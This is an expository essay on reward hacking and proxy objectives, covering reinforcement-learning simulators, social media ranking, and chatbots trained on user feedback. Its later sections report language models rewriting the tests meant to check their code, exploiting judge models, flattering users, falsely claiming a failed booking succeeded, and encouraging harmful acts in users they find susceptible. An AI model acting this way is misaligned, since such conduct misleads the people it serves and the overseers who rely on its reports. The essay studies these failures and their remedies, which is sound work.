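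A health minister might well want that policy. It does better on health and the economy, and it counts as reward hacking only because the researchers included political cost in the true reward and gave it a particular weight. The glucose case depends even more on the choice of objective. Larger learners chose treatments that carried less risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the safer treatment was more expensive. Their true reward measures the patient's expected bill, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and they have in mind a patient who cannot afford the best care. A later study of the same simulator made health the true reward and used a proxy that put more weight on saving money. In experiments like these, someone has to decide whose objective is the true one before anyone can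 say that a system has hacked its reward.

In four cases, the true reward held up as learners grew, then dropped sharply when they reached a certain size and switched to a different strategy. A city that tested a small traffic controller and found it satisfactory would have had no warning of what a larger one would do. Other increases in capability also caused problems. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

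Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by measuring how far a policy's choices differ from those of a smaller policy that people have checked. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The detector that did best on the pandemic task scored 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

### Correlation under a reference policy

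Most of these proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including several that led to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some familiar pattern of behaviour in mind. Among ordinary human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues call that familiar behaviour the base policy, or *reference policy*. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces, which excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. For a public programme, the reference policy could be current practice, so hacking would mean leaving people worse off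 than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse's, and uses it to prove that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback avoids hacking.

The definition leads to a remedy. Let P be the proxy and T the true reward, both measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

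P = rT + √(1 − r²) E

E is an error that has no correlation with T under the reference policy and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy by g, the average true reward by t and the average error by e. Rearranging gives

t = (g − √(1 − r²) e) / r

The designers can measure g but not t or e. If most of the gain in the proxy is error, t may be negative. However, e can become large only if the new policy spends its time in different situations from the old one. The *chi-squared divergence*, D, measures this difference. To calculate it, we take every combination of state and action and add up

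(new share of time − old share of time)² / old share of time

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, implies that e is at most √D. The designers therefore have a guaranteed minimum for the gain they cannot see:

t ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) √D) / r

Because the old share is in the denominator, a policy that moves into rare situations needs a larger rise in the proxy to guarantee a real improvement. Suppose the employment service gives 1% of its course places to long-term unemployed people, and a new policy would give them 50% without changing the mix of people within each group. Then √D is about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any real improvement. If the group already had half the places and the new policy gave it 60%, √D would be 0.2, and a rise of 0.12 standard deviations would be enough.

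Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √D from the return during training. According to the theory, the coefficient on √D should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a more reliable proxy needs a smaller penalty.

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already use a penalty of this general kind, but it applies to the system's choice of actions. Small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the reference policy step by step, yet after some hours the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on D catches this because it counts the states that the patient ends up in. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee. (For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty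 come to the same thing.)

The table shows true reward in three simulators, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
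| Trained on the proxy, penalty based on D | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy was disastrous in all three. The penalty based on D prevented this and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in traffic and glucose. In a test on a language model, a larger reward model was used in place of the true objective. Training without a penalty reduced the true score from 16.4 to 9.2, while the new penalty raised it to 16.9 and the usual one to 16.8, a small difference.

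These figures are for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A real programme could not choose this way, because if it could compute the true reward, it would not need a proxy. It could use the theoretical strength instead, but only if it knows r. To estimate r, it must measure true outcomes for at least some people under current practice, as ARMMAN's researchers began to do with their surveys.

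### Preparing for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same definition but considers every true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. Its method looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these rewards.

To find the worst case, we can split the true reward instead of the proxy. It equals rP plus an error that has no correlation with P. The change in time shares that produces the proxy gain g cannot also produce this error, so only the rest of the change is dangerous. The guaranteed gain becomes

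t ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) √(D − g²)

Suppose the employment service raises the group's share from 50% to 60%, which increases the proxy by 0.18 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, Laidlaw's formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.075 standard deviations, and Liu's guarantees at least 0.092. Liu's guarantee is only modestly higher here, but it requires no extra data.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's method in five environments. This is partly to be expected, since they trained for the worst case and then tested on it. They also report higher average rewards and less variation when the correlation differs from the assumed one, which matters more to a designer who can only guess at r.

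Another version of their method applies when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections, restrictions and political cost. It can find the weights that would make a policy score worst. Officials could use these weights to see which considerations they most need to measure, even if they rejected the rest of the method.

### Other remedies and what they require

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designers wrote a reward which works well in the environments they had in mind. Formally, the probability that they would write a reward R̃ if they intended R is proportional to

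exp(β × J(R̃))

where J(R̃) is the intended return of the behaviour that R̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how careful the designers are. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose the managers of the employment service wrote their reward when all its courses took place in classrooms. Rewards that value online courses highly and rewards that give them no value would have produced the same behaviour, so the stated reward is no evidence about online courses. A cautious planner would avoid them until it had more information. In the original experiments, a simulated robot similarly avoided lava, a type of terrain that its designer had not considered. Someone still has to list the features that might matter, and the calculation takes a lot of computation because it compares the stated reward with all the others the designers could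 have written. The planner could also miss the service's best option by avoiding online courses.

Designers can also stop training early, before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop. A policy's return is its share of time in each situation multiplied by the reward there, added up over all situations. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of possible time shares, and the angle between two directions shows how much the reward functions disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually, the policy reaches the edge of the space, because a share of time cannot fall below zero. Training then changes direction to follow the edge, which may lower the true reward.

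Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop optimising as soon as the next step might reduce the return under some reward within a given angle of the proxy. This provably avoids the decline if the true reward lies within that angle. Designers who don't know the angle have to assume a large one, so they stop sooner and miss improvements that would have been safe. They could instead measure the true outcomes and stop when these get worse, but an employment service would have to wait two years for each measurement.

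A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation by picking at random from the actions a trusted policy might take that score highest on the proxy, say the top tenth. No action is then more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the expected harm from a single decision is at most ten times what that policy would cause. This bound is much less reassuring if the trusted policy sometimes does serious harm.

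If designers know how a learner will exploit the proxy, they can forbid or penalise that behaviour. Osei added a penalty for the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs, which applied whenever the robot covered dirt and also if it was still carrying dirt at the end. In this small world, the total proxy reward always equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events. A hard limit of K such events would therefore guarantee that the true reward is at most K below the proxy.

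With the penalty, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin, compared with none before. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the cheating, but Osei's own count includes one penalised event, because the robot ended the run with a piece it had picked up but not delivered. The experiment used a single layout, and Osei knew both ways of cheating in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only replace the problem of writing a good reward with the problem of writing good constraints. The objection is fair when nobody knows what might go wrong, but it is weaker for a clear prohibition, such as a ban on stopping anyone's benefits.

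*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that trains several estimates of how good each action is and collects several people's ratings of it. When the estimates or the ratings differ, the method treats the reward as less reliable and gives it less weight. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds with simulated raters.

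The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where there is disagreement about it. That is plausible for a chatbot's answer to an unusual question, but it fails for the clinic, where everyone agrees on the number of visits and the reward is still wrong. Many proxies in public services are administrative counts like this one, and discounting would not correct them.

### The price of staying close to current practice

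Several of these methods protect people by keeping the system near something familiar: the reference policy, the environment the designers had in mind or an early stage of training. They therefore also rule out good policies that are unfamiliar. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward raised that reward from −12.26 to −2.65, but the penalised policy reached only −11.17, about 11% of that improvement. The most successful variant of the penalty achieved 21%. The loss was much smaller in traffic and glucose, presumably because good policies there were closer to the reference.

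For social goals, the whole point of the project may be to find a policy that differs from current practice. In an earlier example, sending long-term unemployed people on courses got 20 more people into work, compared with 5 for recent job-losers. If the service has always favoured recent job-losers, a penalty on departures from current practice will tend to preserve that preference. If it has never given a long-term unemployed person a course, D is infinite for any policy that does, and neither Laidlaw's formula nor Liu's can guarantee anything about the result. A programme has the least data about the groups it has neglected, so a cautious method is likely to go on neglecting them.

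The managers can reduce this problem by changing the reference policy before they train the system. They might assign a tenth of the places to long-term unemployed people at random for a trial period. If the correlation were still 0.8, the proxy gain they would need before giving the group half the places would then fall from about 3 standard deviations to 0.8. They could check whether the correlation had changed by following the people in the trial long enough to see whether their jobs last. They could then deploy a slightly different policy, measure true outcomes again and make that policy the next reference, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising a reward in small steps. This is slow, and some people in the trial will get help that doesn't suit them. But it provides evidence about new policies, which a stronger penalty would only keep the system from trying.

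### Reward hacking in large language models

Developers of large language models face the same problem with far more capable learners. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys the research and sorts the behaviour into four levels. At the simplest level, models write longer or more flattering answers because raters tend to prefer them. They also fabricate reasoning to accompany an answer, which works when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Some exploit the blind spots of another model that judges them. Models that can use software tools have rewritten the tests meant to check their code.

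Wang and colleagues explain all this with what they call *proxy compression*. A single score must represent many things people care about, such as truth, tone and safety, so very different answers can receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. They offer this as a hypothesis, but elsewhere they describe reward hacking as inevitable under such conditions. That claim is too strong, because four of Pan's nine faulty proxies did not lower the true reward as the learners got larger.

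The survey also describes evidence that learning apparently harmless shortcuts in training can lead models to deceive people or work around oversight in other tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, repeatedly retraining the judge on the model's latest answers often fails to remove the judge's blind spots, because the judge and the model adapt to each other and can end up sharing them.

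## When the reward is people's own reactions

The reward for a feed or a chatbot is a click, a rating or a vote from the people it serves, and the system can influence those people. A clinic's learning system, by contrast, can raise the number of visits but cannot change what counts as one. A feed can get more clicks by finding posts that its users already want to see, or by changing what they want, believe or feel so that they click more. Click counts alone do not show which happened.

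### One person, several sets of preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem by adding one element to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The reward is written as R(s, a; θ), where s is the state, a is the action and θ here stands for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as s, so the same action may deserve a high reward according to one version of the person and a low one according to another.

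In an invented example, Nina's feed can fill an evening with local news, angry political posts or long background reports. She starts as a political moderate, but one evening of angry posts permanently turns her into a committed partisan. The table shows how much she values an evening of each type of content.

| Nina's preferences | Local news | Angry posts | Background reports |
|---|---|---|---|
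| As a moderate | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| As a partisan | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| After careful reflection | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Over two evenings, the best plan depends on which preferences the designer uses to score it.

| Preferences used for scoring | Local news twice | Angry posts twice | Background reports twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Those she started with | 10 | 6 | 8 |
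| Those she ends with | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Those she would have after reflection | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A feed that learns from clicks uses the first row, because each click comes from Nina as she is at that moment. Whether changing her raises its total reward depends on how far ahead it plans. If it optimises one evening at a time, it shows local news, which scores 5 against 3 for angry posts. If it plans for both evenings with a discount factor γ, it shows angry posts when 3 + 9γ > 5 + 5γ, which means γ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with one permanent change. If the changed person would yield a higher average reward, a learner that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

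Scoring by Nina's final preferences creates a stronger incentive. Angry posts then win 9 to 5 even over a single evening, because they have made her a partisan by the time her preferences are used to score it. Carroll and colleagues argue that learning from human feedback resembles this case, since raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them.

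Her initial preferences seem safer, but optimising for them can trap a person in them. If Nina had joined as a partisan, the feed would be optimised to keep her one. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original wish makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy. Reflective preferences would avoid these faults, but nobody knows what Nina's are, so a designer would have to guess them.

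We cannot tell from the numbers alone which row is right. If we replace the angry posts with running, which many beginners dislike and later enjoy, the same numbers describe a good coach. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious. Under one of their own proposals, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system. If Nina would otherwise read local news, the feed would have to show her only local news, because that is what she likes most as a moderate.

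Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier suggested measuring how much of a feed's engagement depends on having changed people:

D = engagement under actual preferences − engagement the same posts would get under "safe" preferences

Suppose Nina's safe preferences are those of a moderate. Two evenings of angry posts earn 12, but they would have earned 6 if she had stayed a moderate, so D is 6. Subtracting D from the reward leaves 6, and local news earns more, with 10. In practice, the designers must estimate the safe preferences. The researchers trained a model on past choices to predict how people's preferences would drift if the feed picked posts at random.

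In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a reinforcement learner drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a system that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learner scored 35% worse than the one-step system, which scored 40% worse than a learner trained with a penalty. However, the simulated users' preferences changed according to a rule from earlier research, and the researchers wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice.

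### Feeds that predict and feeds that plan

Most well-known ranking systems have relied on prediction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as a reply or a pause of at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. YouTube and Meta have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, which aims at longer-term engagement.

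A system that only predicts the next click can change people without planning to, and the company may then select for that side effect. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test ranking algorithms on users to find the ones that keep people coming back. If one version does this by making people angrier, the company may adopt it even though no person or algorithm intended to make them angry.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

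In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the teams that ran its News Feed. They would help people have "more meaningful social interactions" with friends and family, rather than find relevant content. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The stated aim was people's well-being, and the company accepted a decline in its usual measure of success.

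The company still had to measure whether an interaction was meaningful. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents describing a points system. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political accusation with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a long comment scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, so it ranks higher even if every comment is an insult.

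According to the newspaper, Facebook's researchers found that the change was making the platform an angrier place, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now reached more people. The reward can therefore influence people by changing what they write as well as what they read. The documents suggested that Facebook had another motive besides well-being, which was to reverse a decline in comments and other activity. A Facebook executive replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to deal with this. The company denied that a ranking change had caused the world's political divisions.

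Facebook later changed some of the weights. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that an angry-face reaction had counted five times as much as a like in 2017, and that the company cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content while their overall activity did not fall, so the company seems to have lost little by correcting the proxy.

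### What Twitter's ranking added

Researchers cannot easily use internal documents to separate the effect of ranking from that of people's choice of whom to follow. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to do so, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

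The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
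| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare *revealed preferences*, which a company infers from behaviour, with *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, but people said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the plain timeline. They slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

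The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit recorded their feelings immediately after each tweet, so it cannot show lasting changes in attitude. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. The two results are compatible if each post has a small effect that soon fades. The Facebook and Instagram experiment also could not detect effects on everyone at once, such as politicians writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards them.

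### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of one type of content by changing people's real feeds on X (formerly Twitter). *Science* published a later version in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's help. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, including support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. The extension moved posts that showed at least four of these signs.

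The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or left the feed alone. In the other, with 529 people, it either added hostile posts or did nothing. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

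| Change to the feed | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects, two points on a 100-point scale, to about three years' change in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effects sound large, but both intervals come close to zero. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about five points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and five points angrier when they saw more. These emotional effects no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in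 political feelings lasts.

A company would also want to know whether the gentler feed reduces engagement. The 2024 text reports no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the published version, reports that people with the gentler feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 figures, participants also liked a smaller share of posts (4.15% instead of 4.96%), so the two accounts differ mostly on whether the drop was statistically significant.

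The experiment does not prove that X's algorithm favours hostility. In the 2024 text, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing more political posts. Milli's audit found extra hostility, but it covered an earlier period and relied on readers' judgements of what was hostile.

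### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

For chatbots, the usual sign of this problem is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In two public accounts, the company said the update flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

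OpenAI partly blamed a reward it had added based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so this remains the company's own diagnosis.

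The testing failed for a related reason. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A live test of whether people like a model uses much the same signal as the training, so it is a poor check on a model that has learned to please.

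Experiments support the suspicion about ratings. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet rated its answers as higher in quality and trusted it more. Flattery has remained a problem since the GPT-4o update, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists it among the basic forms of reward hacking in language models.

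### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a language model on user feedback. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards those that had received a thumbs-up and away from those that had received a thumbs-down.

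Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. The chatbot also learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it. It also learned to agree with any political view, however extreme.

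In these tests every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made only 2% of therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to behave properly with everyone else.

An invented calculation shows why. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 30% to 90% among the 2%, and lowers it from 80% to 10% among the rest. Encouraging everyone changes the average by

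0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.7 = −0.674

so a chatbot that had to treat all users alike would learn to give good advice. One that can recognise the susceptible users gains 0.012 by encouraging only them. This is a tiny gain, and training can miss gains of that size. In Williams and colleagues' experiment it did not. The researchers had described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but they report that the result did not rely on that particular description.

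Paid raters offer some protection here, because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person reacting to its answers.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem to begin with. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

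The main weakness of this evidence is that no real people took part. The researchers decided how the susceptible users would react, and some of their scenarios are deliberately unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist and give recognisable signs, but not how many there are. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

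### Training to win customers, votes and followers

Companies and campaigns also compete for people's reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. In the more successful of two training methods, the model learned to produce the winning version and to predict what the audience had thought of both.

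The table gives results for that method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The last two columns show how many messages another language model flagged as false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
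| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked for populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, 18 of the 20 rates they measured rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The other two were the rates of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell under both methods.

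Some of the headline figures exaggerate the pattern. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Deception can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Only about an extra 0.3% of its pitches were misleading, so even if all of those had won, they would have added less than 0.2 points to a gain of 5.9. Llama seems to have become more persuasive in mostly honest ways while also becoming slightly less honest, unless the checks missed subtler exaggeration.

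In the only test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones for sales. El and Zou did not run a similar test for votes or social media.

### Asking people what they value

One response is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the 20 or so tweets they had collected for each person, picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and partisan than the ones Twitter had picked. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

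Supporters of stated preferences argue that clicks record impulses that people may regret. They can cite surveys in which Americans say that platforms spread divisive content and shouldn't. Defenders of revealed preferences can reply that stating a preference commits people to nothing, that few users answer surveys, and that people may name worthy articles they would never read. The evidence from Twitter gives each side some support. In the company's own tests, people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement, but the audit's participants rated the political tweets selected by that ranking lower than those in the plain timeline.

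For a social goal, the more serious difficulty is that clicks and surveys both measure what is good for the user. A reader may sincerely want to see attacks on the other party, and still want them on reflection. A feed that changes people also changes their stated preferences, so a partisan Nina would ask for angry posts in a survey as readily as she would click on them. Surveys are probably the better guide to regret, but the feed's designers still have to decide what they owe to people other than the user.

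Some researchers therefore add a social objective directly. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a score for ranking posts, and Piccardi's experiment developed from this approach. Milli and colleagues tried a mild version that used hostility only to break ties between tweets the reader wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Someone still has to define hostility, and a company that defined it for a whole country would have considerable political power.

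### Rewarding agreement across divides

*Bridging-based ranking* favours content that people who usually disagree both value. X uses it for Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate. Its model breaks down each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being told who is on which side. Suppose two equally generous raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1 and the overall average is 0.5. If one rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the note's viewpoint accounts for the whole difference and its helpfulness is 0. If both rate a note 0.9, its helpfulness is 0.4. X publishes a note only when its helpfulness passes a threshold, so a large majority on one side is not enough to get a note published.

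Requiring agreement from both sides makes it harder to succeed by pleasing one group, as partisan posts do under engagement ranking. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once a note appeared on it. Their study measured the effect of corrections and does not show what would happen if a platform ranked a whole feed this way. Most proposed notes never appear because the two sides do not agree on them. A feed with the same rule might bury a minority's justified complaint because the majority disliked hearing it.

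### Longer horizons and user control

Rewarding engagement over a longer horizon helps when a harm eventually reduces engagement, and makes things worse when the harm increases it. A clickbait headline earns a click today but makes people trust the feed less, so a system that predicts only the next click will choose it, while one that plans for months may not. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a learner time to profit from changing people, as it did with Nina.

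Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result offers little reassurance about better training methods.

Users could also choose the objective themselves. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents Piccardi's extension as a step towards giving people more control over their feeds. But the experiment assigned the changes at random, so it did not test whether people would choose a calmer feed or keep using it. Existing controls can be weak. When Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in 2022, it found that "dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations.

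Even when a control works, a person's earlier and later instructions can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what she wants now, but if it obeys, her earlier instruction has no effect. A feed could delay such changes by a day, which would protect a user from an impulse but not from a slow change in what they want.
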